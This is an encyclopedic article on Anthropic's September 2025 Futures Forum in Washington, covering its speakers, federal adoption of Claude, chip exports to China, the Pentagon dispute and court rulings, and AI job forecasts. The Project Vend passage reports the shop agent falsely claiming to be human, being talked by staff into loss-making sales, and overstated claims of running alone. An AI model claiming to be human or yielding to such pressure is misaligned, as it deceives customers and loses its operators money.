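# The Anthropic Futures Forum in Washington, DC, September 2025

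## The event, its speakers and what was announced

The Anthropic Futures Forum was a half-day event that Anthropic, an American artificial intelligence company, hosted at Union Station in Washington, DC, on Monday 15 September 2025. Anthropic executives told an audience of officials, researchers and policy analysts that AI was about to become far more capable. They said they wanted government to adopt the technology quickly, keep advanced chips from China, require AI companies to disclose their safety tests, and prepare for job losses. Anthropic later reused the name for an event in Canberra, which Capital Brief covered in *Mr Amodei goes to Canberra*.

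Anthropic was founded in 2021. Its main product is Claude, a family of large language models (systems that learn from huge amounts of text to write, answer questions and produce code). People use Claude as a chat assistant, and companies build it into their own software. On the forum's web page, Anthropic described itself as one of the ten most valuable private companies in the United States and said Claude had millions of daily users. Shortly before the event, Jack Clark, a co-founder and the head of policy, told Axios that the company's annual recurring revenue was $5 billion (*Inside Anthropic's D.C. blitz*).

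Anthropic wanted both rules for its industry and federal customers. FedScoop's *Anthropic makes its pitch to DC*, one of three detailed press reports from the day, described the company as one of several AI firms trying to expand their business with the government. For most of the morning, speakers mixed sales pitches with policy arguments, often in the same speech.

### The setting in Washington

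According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic's Big Washington Push* (September 2025), the AI industry had recently pledged up to $200 million to new super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they stay independent of candidates. A Senate staffer commented to TIME's reporter on the number of AI lobbyists now coming to introduce themselves. Anthropic spent $1.01 million on in-house lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, according to Legis1.

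Congress had spent months considering how to regulate AI and had stalled. One dispute was over whether states should be free to write their own AI laws. Lawmakers had left a moratorium on such laws out of the large budget act passed that summer, but two days after the forum Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said that the idea was still under consideration and that he was working on it with the White House (Axios, 2025). Anthropic, by contrast, had backed state regulation the week before the forum by endorsing SB 53, a California bill that would make developers of the most advanced models publish how they assess danger. Few other companies in the industry endorsed the bill.

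### The programme

Anthropic published this agenda:

| Time | Session | Speaker or moderator |
|---|---|---|
| 9:30–10:00 | Registration and networking | |
| 10:00–10:40 | Keynote | Jack Clark |
| | AI and government | Kate Jensen |
| | AI's economic impacts | Sarah Heck |
| 10:40–11:15 | Fireside chat | Dario Amodei |
| 11:15–2:00 | Demonstrations and lunch | |
| 11:30–11:55 | Claude for National Security | Tarun Chhabra |
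| 12:00–12:25 | Claude for Scientific Acceleration | Jonah Cool |
| 12:30–12:55 | The New Economics of Work | Sarah Heck |
| 1:00–1:25 | What Is Agentic AI, Really? | Ashley Zlatinov |

The three opening talks shared forty minutes, so none can have gone into much detail. In the keynote, Clark forecast that AI systems would outdo Nobel Prize winners in many fields by the end of 2026 or 2027. Jensen, the head of sales and partnerships, followed by arguing for government use of AI and warned that China was adopting the technology faster. Anthropic chose a sales executive for this talk, so it may have been meant partly to win government customers. Heck, then head of external affairs, spoke on the economy, but the press reports quote nothing from that talk.

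Amodei, a co-founder and the chief executive, had the longest slot. Clark interviewed him, so no outsider questioned him on the main stage. Washington Technology's *Anthropic CEO sees 3 areas where policymakers can help with AI* (2025) grouped his requests under chip export controls, basic guardrails and support for people who lose their jobs. Speaking to an audience that included federal officials, Amodei said parts of the government were doing "exactly the wrong things" on chips.

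The breakout sessions ran one after another, with five minutes between them, so a visitor could attend all four while the demonstrations stayed open. Chhabra, who led the session on national security, was Anthropic's head of national security policy and had come from the White House. According to the Aspen Security Forum's speaker profile, *Tarun Chhabra*, he coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council from 2021 to 2025 and led the development of US policy on export controls. He was now helping Anthropic argue for such controls on chips.

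The agenda lists Cool and Zlatinov without job titles. Cool was Anthropic's head of life sciences partnerships by February 2026, when Fortune interviewed him about the use of Claude in biology laboratories for *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026). That role fits the subject of his session, though he may have held a different one in September 2025.

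Zlatinov's session was about AI agents, the central idea of Anthropic's invitation. Most people in 2025 knew AI as an assistant that answers a question and then waits for the next one. Anthropic defined an agent as a system that pursues a task autonomously once it has a goal, and compared it to a "virtual collaborator" that takes a complex project from start to finish. The user of an assistant reads each answer and chooses what to ask next, whereas an agent decides on the next step itself, perhaps dozens of times, and can use software to act on the world. Anthropic claimed that such systems would fundamentally change how businesses operate and how government delivers services.

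All five billed speakers worked for Anthropic. The company had also promised visitors "expert advice from enterprise, small business, and government leaders", which suggests that outsiders took part in the smaller sessions, but it named none of them in the agenda. TIME identified two, both economists, on a panel after Amodei's conversation: Andrew Johnston of the White House Council of Economic Advisers and Heather Long, chief economist at the Navy Federal Credit Union. Johnston was sceptical that AI posed a severe short-term threat to workers, and Long was more worried. TIME did not give the panel's title, but it was very probably Heck's session on work, since the subject matches. The press coverage includes no other outside panellist's name and no account of the sessions on national security, science and agents, so the agenda is the only evidence of what took place in those three.

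### The audience and the exhibits

TIME reported that more than 500 people attended, including State Department staff, AI safety researchers and people from think tanks. Anthropic had closed registration and opened a waiting list, citing "overwhelming interest". TIME's reporter had been to several AI conferences in the city and found that they kept getting bigger and better organised. The reporter described this one as both an advertisement for Anthropic and a rallying cry to the capital's power brokers.

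To show how far the technology had come, the company displayed two machine-written poems about autumn in Washington, one from 2018 and one by Claude Opus 4.1, then its top model. TIME's reporter credited the newer poem with metaphors and a workable rhyme scheme. It includes the lines "Where Lincoln watches seasons turn / And autumn gilds the Reflecting Pool", and rhymes "turn" with "turn" two lines later. Computer-written verse in 2018 rarely held together for long, so the comparison does illustrate improvement over seven years. But two poems picked by the company can't show how fast models were improving in 2025, when critics were arguing that progress had slowed and Amodei told the forum that it would continue at a similar pace.

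The exhibit in the lobby was a better test of the forum's theme, because it showed an agent at work. Project Vend was a vending machine for which Claude set prices, handled odd customer requests and oversaw deliveries. It began in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where the company and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a little refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Claude had to maintain the stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. The equipment was simple, but it was difficult to run the business for weeks with customers who were free to argue.

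The shop did badly at first. It lost money, and Anthropic's employees found that they could talk Claude into selling goods at a heavy loss, especially cubes of tungsten, a very dense metal. In April 2025 Claude began to claim that it was human. A company representative told TIME that Claude had said it would deliver products "in person", next to the machine, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Nikhil Bhargava, an engineering lead at Anthropic, said at the forum that the machine was still a loss leader, partly because Claude was too generous with discounts for friends and family, but that it was "still in business all on its own".

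That last phrase was an overstatement. In its second *Project Vend* report (December 2025), Anthropic acknowledged that the agents "still needed a great deal of human support". People stacked the shelves, delivered the goods and stepped in when customers outwitted the software. Anthropic attributed many of the bad decisions to training its models to be helpful, which made Claude behave more like a friend who wants to be nice than like a shopkeeper. By then, newer models, better tools and a rule that Claude must check costs and delivery times before quoting them had largely ended the loss-making weeks. Staff could still fool it, though, and once got it to announce that one of them had been elected chief executive of the business.

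Visitors who had just heard forecasts of AI at the level of a Nobel laureate could meet an agent in the lobby that struggled to run a fridge at a profit. These are compatible, because a model can be strong at hard, well-defined problems and still give in to a customer who pressures it. In its follow-up, Anthropic put the remaining gap between "capable" and "completely robust". For an agency considering giving work to an agent, robustness matters at least as much as capability.

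### Announcements at the forum and around it

Anthropic seems to have announced nothing new on stage. FedScoop, Washington Technology and TIME all reported on the speeches, and none of them mentions a new product or policy proposal. The speakers did bring up earlier news. Jensen talked about the company's OneGov deal, under which the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, lets federal bodies buy Claude for $1 for a year. Amodei referred to Anthropic's recent decision to stop supplying Chinese companies and their subsidiaries, and the company had already endorsed SB 53. On jobs, Amodei asked for a government policy "to cushion the blow" and then said that he did not quite know what it should be.

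The closest thing to new information was Jensen's account of demand. According to FedScoop's report of the talk, he said dozens of agencies had expressed interest in the $1 offer and hundreds of thousands of government workers were already using Claude. These are Anthropic's own figures about its sales, and the agencies that expressed interest had not necessarily signed up.

No recording or transcript of the forum appears to be public, so the claim that there was no launch can't be checked directly. The event page has buttons for watching a livestream and the sessions, but it holds no video. Its livestream notice gives the date as 15 July 2025, two months before the event, apparently because of leftover template text. The quotations are probably accurate, since FedScoop and TIME independently give Amodei's line about "basic transparency requirements around models" in the same words. At least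 one of the three reports would almost certainly have mentioned a major announcement from the main stage, but a smaller one could have gone unnoticed in a breakout session that no reporter wrote up.

Around the time of the forum, on Friday 12 September, Axios reported that Anthropic planned to double its Washington staff and open an official office there in 2026, having outgrown its coworking space. The staff would work on product, policy, and trust and safety. Axios gave no headcount, so the size of the expansion is hard to judge, though doubling a team that worked in a coworking space may not add many people. Clark attributed the plan to the speed of AI progress. He said lawmakers had to prepare for AI to reshape American industries within a year, and that the hardest idea to get across to them was how much faster things were about to move. He expected AI to be a huge issue in the 2026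 midterms and the 2028 presidential election.

The other item, released on the day of the forum, was a new edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic's recurring report on how people use Claude across occupations and places. Semafor's *Anthropic presses lawmakers on AI's economic impact* (2025) highlighted the finding that Washington, DC, used the company's tools more than any state did.

### The rest of the week

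The forum opened a week of events, and Amodei and Clark gave much the same message to several audiences. They told a small group of reporters that they would press lawmakers and administration officials for export controls, national transparency rules and a federal policy on job automation.

On Wednesday 17 September they appeared at the Axios AI+ DC Summit, an afternoon conference that Axios held at the Mellon Auditorium. This time an outsider interviewed them, the Axios chief executive Jim VandeHei, and Amodei used harsher language than at his own event. He said that letting American companies sell chips to China could prove the "most disastrous national security decision" of the presidential term (Axios, 2025). Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, also spoke at the summit and took a different view of the race with China, describing it as a contest for market share in chips and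 models.

The forum is easy to confuse with the Economic Futures Symposium, another half-day event, held at Georgetown University's Capitol Campus. Anthropic was behind both, and Amodei and Clark spoke at both. Amodei opened the symposium, and Clark took questions from the economist Tyler Cowen of George Mason University. Outside speakers then presented ideas for economic policy, so the symposium was more open than the main stage at Union Station. The university's account, the McCourt School of Public Policy's *McCourt and Anthropic explore the promise and uncertainty posed by AI's impacts*, is dated 18 September but does not give the day of the event.

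Clark told Axios beforehand that he and Amodei would meet members of the House and Senate on Capitol Hill, including party leaders and committee heads. They would tell the members to expect AI products on a far larger scale in their constituents' lives. Press reports from that week do not name the members or describe how they responded.

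## Government use of Claude and chip exports to China

Jensen and Amodei both based their arguments on the rivalry with China and presented their subjects as matters of national security. Jensen wanted the government to use AI sooner, while Amodei wanted it to stop American companies from selling China the chips that AI runs on.

### Jensen's case for rapid adoption

As FedScoop reported the talk, Jensen's argument has four steps:

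1. American laboratories are at the frontier of AI development.
2. China is adopting AI faster, in government services, in industry and in dealings with citizens.
3. A country gains little from inventing a powerful technology if it is slow to deploy it.
4. So US agencies should adopt AI now.

The argument depends mostly on the second step, and Jensen's reported remarks include no figures for it. "Adoption" could mean the share of factories that use AI, the number of people who use a chatbot or the number of officials with an account, and a country can lead on one of these and trail on another. The third step is plausible, but it is about whole economies, and federal agencies are only a small part of one. A faster benefits office would be worth having regardless of competition with China, but it wouldn't obviously make the United States safer. The security argument is much stronger for the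 armed forces and the intelligence agencies.

Anthropic had three arrangements that made it easy for agencies to follow this advice. One was the $1 OneGov deal it had signed with the General Services Administration (GSA) in August 2025, which was open to all three branches of government. The price was per agency, regardless of headcount, according to GSA (2025), and Anthropic provided technical support. OpenAI and Google made similar offers.

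Claude for Government also had FedRAMP High certification, the strictest level in the government's programme for vetting cloud services, so federal workers could use it with sensitive but unclassified data.

The third was a July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon, which Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) puts at $200 million. That was the maximum, which Anthropic would earn only if the Pentagon ordered that much work. The agreement was an "other transaction agreement", a type of contract that is exempt from many ordinary procurement rules and suits prototypes. Jensen said Anthropic was using it to plan pilot projects with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office.

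Jensen ran Anthropic's sales and so had a commercial interest in the argument. That doesn't make it wrong, but a price of $1 raises the question of what Anthropic expects later. Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, gave a sceptical answer in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). Tillipman worries more about habit than technology. Staff build their projects and routines around one product during the cheap year, and by renewal, switching is so tedious that the agency has little bargaining power left. GSA officials responded by citing savings of $1.6 billion for OneGov as a whole. One of them said in May 2026 that the AI offers had made such tools available to about 3.4 million people. Many of them may never have used the tools.

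The renewal proved Tillipman partly right. Anthropic extended the $1 offer by a month, to 31 October 2026, as Will reported in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (2026). On 27 October GSA announced a new agreement with a 40% discount on usage, according to Wilkinson's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). Agencies that had paid $1 for a year would now pay according to how much they used Claude. But the agreement has no minimum purchase, and OpenAI has a discounted deal that runs to the end of 2028, so agencies have kept some leverage.

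### The dispute over surveillance

Jensen spoke as if slowness in government were the main obstacle to adoption, but two days later Semafor reported on obstacles created by Anthropic itself. In *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use*, Albergotti (2025) cited two anonymous senior officials who said the company had turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement. The contractors wanted to use Claude for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits domestic surveillance, which limited what the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement could do with Claude.

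The officials objected to both the refusals and the wording of the policy. The policy did not define "domestic surveillance" in a law enforcement context, so Anthropic could interpret the term broadly, and the officials suspected the company of enforcing it selectively for political reasons. One of them thought Anthropic was making a moral judgement about how these agencies do their jobs. By comparison, OpenAI's policy banned "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which implies that monitoring with legal authority is acceptable. The refusals were a problem for some contractors because Claude was the only leading model cleared for certain top secret settings. Anthropic declined to comment.

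Albergotti compared Claude with ordinary office software, arguing that an agency that has bought Excel does not need Microsoft's permission to keep track of weapons with it. On this view, a supplier that sells to the government should let the government decide how to use the product.

By Jensen's reasoning, the refusals had a downside, since people in government were ready to deploy the technology and the company said no. Anthropic could answer that it never meant adoption for every purpose. Amodei told the forum that the United States had to beat China, "but we need to not destroy ourselves in the process". This is a reasonable answer, because some of what China does quickly with AI is surveillance that few Americans would want to match. But it leaves open who decides which uses are acceptable, and the Pentagon and Anthropic went to court over that question in 2026.

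### The Pentagon's ultimatum

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement, or for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and demanded that Anthropic accept such a term by 27 February. The company refused on 26 February. These dates come from the later appeals court opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

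On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and GSA (2026) announced the same day that it was removing the company from its main purchasing schedule. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. This label allows the government to exclude a supplier whose products might expose it to spying or sabotage, and stops other contractors from using those products in defence work. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the move unprecedented.

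The Pentagon's main reason was reliability. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could alter Claude's guardrails and its weights, the numbers inside a model that determine its behaviour. He also cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to media reports in the court record, the operation was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael took the questioning as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software, while the company suggested there had been a misunderstanding. The Pentagon's position also rested on the principle that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the military uses a lawful tool.

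Anthropic gave different reasons for the two prohibitions. It said AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, a technical judgement that could change as models improve. It opposed domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, however much the technology improves. Anthropic answered the fear of a shutdown by saying it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), it also argued that it cannot control its models after they are deployed in classified settings.

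That reply applies to the version of Claude the Pentagon already has. It is weaker for later versions, because Anthropic trains each one and decides in training what it will refuse to do. A military customer that wants to stay up to date has to keep accepting new models from the company. The appeals court later relied on this point.

### Two courts and two answers

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March 2026. In California, Judge Rita Lin paused the government's measures on 26 March, and GSA restored Claude to its purchasing schedule. Her final ruling on 27 August mostly favoured Anthropic, as Alder reported in *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). Lin found that the administration had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it the notice that due process requires and ignored established procedure.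 She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor, but that the broader measures were "illegal and baseless". She also noted that officials were discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model, in sensitive settings, which they would be unlikely to do with a company they suspected of sabotage.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, instead sided with the Pentagon on the other designation. In April it declined to suspend that designation while the case went on, because it did not want to manage the Pentagon's AI supply "during an active military conflict". On 25 September it ruled for the Pentagon 2–1.

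The judges disagreed mainly about the word "manipulate". The 2018 procurement law behind the designation covers the risk that someone may manipulate a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that this requires no bad motive, so Anthropic's good intentions in shaping what Claude will refuse to do were irrelevant. The majority also noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", she concluded that it was about subversion and deception, which do not describe a contractor openly enforcing limits in its own contract. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's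 terms or risk the same label.

Henderson's reading seems more natural for a law about supply chain security. Almost any vendor that updates its software and restricts its use could qualify under the majority's reading. But the majority identified a practical problem, and under Henderson's reading the Pentagon would have to solve it by other means, such as buying from someone else.

The two rulings are easier to reconcile on the statutes than on motive. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law, which has a narrower definition of supply chain risk. On free speech, however, Lin found retaliation, while the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. The rulings left the government's measures as follows:

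| Measure | Court | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to all agencies to stop using Claude | California | Blocked |
| Hegseth's order barring military contractors from any business with Anthropic | California | Blocked |
| Designation under the narrower law | California | Struck down, 27 August 2026 |
| Designation under the 2018 procurement law | D.C. Circuit | Upheld, 25 September 2026 |

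On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample. The petition appears to still be pending in early December 2026, so the Pentagon and its contractors remain barred from using Claude for defence work. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

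Use of Claude has grown fast in the rest of government. In *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026), Anthropic reports about 500 federal, state and local organisations as users and a twentyfold rise in usage across federal civilian agencies in a year. These are the seller's own figures, and the rise may have started from a small base. Still, the civilian agencies have largely done what Jensen asked, while the Pentagon, for which the national security argument was strongest, has done the opposite.

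### Amodei's case against selling chips to China

Amodei argued that American companies should not sell advanced chips to China. He considered AI a security matter first and a market second. According to Washington Technology, he called it the biggest threat and the biggest opportunity for national security in a century, and TIME quoted his complaint about officials who "still think this is an economic race to diffuse our technology". He also said that chips are the ingredient of AI in which the United States has the greatest advantage, because the technology for making them is so difficult. Two days later, he told Axios' summit that chips may be the only advantage the country has.

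The conclusion also depends on China being unable to make up for the missing chips with its own soon, and on Amodei's forecast of how capable AI is about to become. Even a short lead in 2027 could matter a great deal to an army or an intelligence service if systems that outdo Nobel laureates are a year or two away, but it would matter much less if they are decades away.

Amodei expected listeners to suspect a commercial motive. He said Anthropic had given up hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue when it stopped supplying Chinese companies, and that it was asking chipmakers to accept the same rule, not trying to "manipulate" the chip market. Giving up that revenue is some evidence of sincerity, because a company that cared only about sales would have kept the customers. But the reported figure has no time period, so it is hard to compare with the $5 billion in annual recurring revenue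 that Clark had mentioned a few days before. Anthropic also competes with Chinese AI developers and would gain if they had worse chips. Even if Anthropic is sincere, its consistency doesn't show whether the policy works.

The comparison between models and chips is also imperfect, in a way that supports Amodei's argument. A mistaken chip sale is harder to undo because Nvidia can't easily take the chip back, whereas Anthropic can cut off a customer who uses Claude over the internet at any time.

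Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser who saw the race with China as a contest for market share, called it a "business strategy". The usual argument for this view is that developers who build on American chips keep buying them, that this revenue funds the next generation of chips, and that a ban would give Chinese chipmakers a protected home market. Nvidia and AMD, the American companies with the most to sell, also opposed strict controls.

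In August 2025 Trump announced that he was easing the controls on condition that Nvidia and AMD give the US government 15% of their revenue from sales to China. The arrangement fits neither theory well, because paying the Treasury doesn't reduce any danger the chips pose in Chinese hands, and the levy makes it harder for American companies to win market share. Amodei told the Axios summit that selling these chips was "mortgaging our future as a country" (Axios).

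Both sides agree that the United States leads in chips, but Amodei would use that lead to keep China from building the most powerful systems, while Krishnan would use it to sell chips as widely as possible. Much of their apparent disagreement about what the race is probably comes from different expectations about how soon transformative AI will arrive. Someone who expects it by 2027 can accept that a ban will push China to develop good chips by 2035, but someone who expects decades of gradual competition can't, because by then the lost market would matter more than the brief delay. The dispute also involves more straightforward factual questions, such as how fast Chinese chipmakers can improve and how easily Chinese companies can get around the rules.

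Jensen's talk is hard to reconcile with Amodei's on this point. Jensen said China was ahead in putting AI to use, even though it was already short of the best chips. If that is right, export controls do little to slow the kind of progress that worried Jensen. The two arguments are compatible only if building the most powerful models and using existing ones widely are separate contests, and chips matter much more for building models than for using them.

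### Export controls since the forum

In December 2025 Trump loosened the chip controls further. He announced on Truth Social that Nvidia could sell its H200, a more powerful chip than those in the August arrangement, to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the US government.

The administration has also used export controls on Anthropic's own products. In June 2026 it restricted two new Claude models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, over concerns that someone could bypass their security safeguards. It lifted the restrictions a few weeks later, after officials and the company agreed on guardrails. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported the end of the ban on 1 July. Officials had in effect accepted Amodei's premise that AI is a security matter, but they restricted his company's models after loosening the rules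 on chips.

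## Forecasts of AI progress and the risk to jobs

Much of what Anthropic asked of the federal government depended on Clark's forecast that AI would outperform Nobel Prize winners in many disciplines by the end of 2026 or 2027. Under that forecast, officials had between fifteen and twenty-seven months to prepare.

### AI at the level of a Nobel laureate

Anthropic calls such a system "powerful AI". In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei defined it as a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, can use a computer like a remote employee, and can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies at once, which Amodei described as a "country of geniuses". This definition is more demanding than Clark's forecast, because a model could outperform laureates on hard problems and still be unable to manage a project for two weeks.

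By December 2026 the forecast had come true in mathematics. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), cites the solution of the Navier-Stokes problem as an example of AI speeding up research. The problem concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow, and is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but solving this problem is work of that standard.

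Mathematics suits AI unusually well, though, because checking a proof doesn't require a laboratory, whereas ideas in biology and chemistry still need experiments. Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). People therefore still lead about three quarters of that work, even though the company has strong reasons to hand over more. Clark's forecast for "many" disciplines probably won't come true by the earlier of its two dates, but it could by the later one.

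### The forecast about code

Amodei's forecasting record was already under discussion at the time of the forum. Six months before it, he had said that AI would write 90% of code within six months, a prediction TIME called incorrect. A year after the forum, Anthropic disclosed in its filing to go public that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) used that figure in its headline.

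So the forecast came true inside Anthropic, at most about a year late. But Amodei had been talking about code in general, and Anthropic is far from a typical employer of programmers because it makes the tool and its engineers know it especially well. Most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, according to Carollo and colleagues. Nobody counts all the code that programmers write, but AI's share is very probably well below 90%.

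Claude's share of the code is also different from its share of the work. An engineer may spend all day telling Claude what to build, reading the results and sending half of them back, without writing any of the code.

A similar delay would move Clark's forecast to about 2028, which is still soon by the standards of legislation. Anthropic's leaders have also underestimated AI progress. Cowen (2025), introducing a podcast interview with Clark, said that Clark had done so repeatedly.

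### Amodei's argument and Helberg's reply

Amodei said the cotton gin affected only one industry, whereas AI "relates to all kinds of cognitive skills". People who lose work to an ordinary machine can move to an industry it doesn't affect, but those who lose an office job to AI may find that it has also reduced hiring in the other occupations they could have tried. Amodei concluded that government would have to soften the shock. He doubted that anything could cushion it fully, according to Washington Technology, but thought people "deserve to know" that large job losses were possible.

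The cotton gin is an awkward example because it made cleaning cotton so cheap that planters grew far more of it, which increased the demand for enslaved labour in the fields. Cheaper software could likewise lead companies to want more of it, and more people to specify and check it. Electricity and computers also spread to almost every industry without causing lasting mass unemployment. For Amodei's conclusion to hold, AI must therefore both affect many industries and be able to do the new jobs that economic growth creates. Powerful AI as he defines it could do those jobs, but Claude in 2025 could not, so his argument about jobs depends on the forecast of powerful AI being right.

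At the Axios summit two days later, Amodei said government would probably have to "provide for people" during the transition, and suggested taxing AI companies. Jacob Helberg, a White House economic adviser, argued at the same event for leaving more of the adjustment to private industry. Axios' *Washington's next big debate* quotes him saying the top-down approach underestimates "the incredible adaptability and resourcefulness of the private sector".

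The mixed record of government retraining schemes gives Helberg's view some support. But he was arguing against government having to hold the hands of "every single person getting displaced", which is more than Amodei had asked for. Employers also have little reason to pay for retraining someone who will then work elsewhere. Other politicians at the summit took positions in between. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, proposed that technology companies pay into a trust fund for workers, and Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, suggested a public agency to employ young graduates for a few years so that they don't lose their skills.

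### Productivity and job losses

Andrew Johnston of the White House Council of Economic Advisers made a more precise objection at the forum, telling the audience, according to TIME, "You have to have enormous productivity gains in order to have enormous job losses". Total output is the number of workers multiplied by output per worker. If 10% of workers lose their jobs and output stays the same, each remaining worker must produce about 11% more. If half lose their jobs, output per worker must double. Statisticians would notice gains of that size, and in Johnston's view AI had not yet proved effective enough to produce them.

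In *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*, an interview by 冯 (2026) for the Chinese outlet Yicai, the Harvard economist Jason Furman, who chaired the same council under President Obama, said that US labour productivity had grown by an average of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019. He estimated that AI had contributed perhaps half a percentage point in total over that period.

An 11% gain would be extraordinary in one year but less so over five. If output grows by 2% a year while employment falls by 2% a year, productivity has to grow by about 4% a year, roughly twice the recent rate. Clark's own growth forecast makes large job losses harder to explain. In the same introduction, Cowen reports that Clark expected AI to bring economic growth of 3–5%, not the 20–30% that some enthusiasts predict. If output and productivity both grew by 4% a year, employment would not fall.

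Johnston's argument has two limits. It applies to the whole economy, so a single occupation could shrink sharply without much effect on the national figures. It is also about output per worker, not cost. A company that replaces ten clerks with software costing nearly as much as their wages makes its remaining staff look far more productive, but creates little new wealth that could pay for jobs elsewhere.

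Heather Long, the credit union economist on the same panel, feared that AI could speed up job losses if a recession came within two years. The argument doesn't cover this case, because output also falls in a recession, so employers can shed many workers without a large gain in productivity. The invented figures below illustrate this.

| Situation | Output | Workers | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
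| Before | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| AI replaces a tenth of workers, output unchanged | 100 | 90 | 1.11 |
| Recession | 92 | 90 | 1.02 |
| Recovery without rehiring | 100 | 90 | 1.11 |

In the recession row, a tenth of the workers have lost their jobs and productivity has risen by only 2%. Johnston's large gain comes later, if demand returns and employers use AI instead of hiring people back. By then the workers have been unemployed for a year or two, so an official who waits for the productivity figures will act late. The recession had not begun by November 2026, but Long's two-year forecast runs until September 2027.

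### The Economic Index report

Anthropic's evidence about AI at work came from its own customers. On the day of the forum, it published *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), which analyzed about one million conversations with Claude from August 2025. Software sorted the conversations by task, using the Labor Department's classification of occupations, and their approximate locations came from internet addresses.

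To compare places of different sizes, the researchers divided each place's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, meaning people aged 15 to 64. A score of 1 means a place uses Claude as much as its population would suggest. Washington scored 3.82, just ahead of Utah at 3.78 and well ahead of California at 2.13. The city has about 0.225% of the country's working-age population but accounted for about 1,800 of the roughly 208,000 American conversations in the sample, or about 0.86%.

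The score is weak evidence of AI use in government, though it suited a company that was courting Washington. The geographic data covers only free and Pro accounts on Claude's consumer website, not the government version of the product. Commuters from Maryland and Virginia may inflate the score, because their conversations at work count towards Washington's usage but they aren't counted in its population. According to Axios' *Anthropic data shows uneven AI adoption*, many people in the city were using Claude for job searches and writing. Some of them may have been trying to leave government in a year of deep cuts to the federal workforce.

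The findings on delegation matter more for jobs. Appel and colleagues call a conversation "directive" if the user hands over a whole task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. These conversations rose from 27% of the total around the start of 2025 to 39% in August. Among businesses that build Claude into their own software, 77% of use followed patterns the researchers class as automation, compared with about half on the website.

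Part of the rise may be due to Anthropic's use of a newer model to classify the August conversations. When the researchers reclassified them with the older model, the automated share of website use was 45% instead of 49%. Delegation still rose clearly, but the report's claim that automation had overtaken collaboration for the first time may depend on which model was used.

Appel and colleagues also offer two explanations for the rise, which would affect workers differently. If Claude can do more tasks, the people who used to do them are at greater risk. If users have become better at delegating, the workers who adapt fastest may earn more. A change in who was using Claude could also have contributed.

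The usage data cannot show whether anyone lost a job. It contains no wages or headcounts, and it comes from one company's product. A conversation in which Claude writes a marketing plan looks the same whether the user is an employee saving time, an owner who has just dismissed the marketing manager, or a student who would never have hired one.

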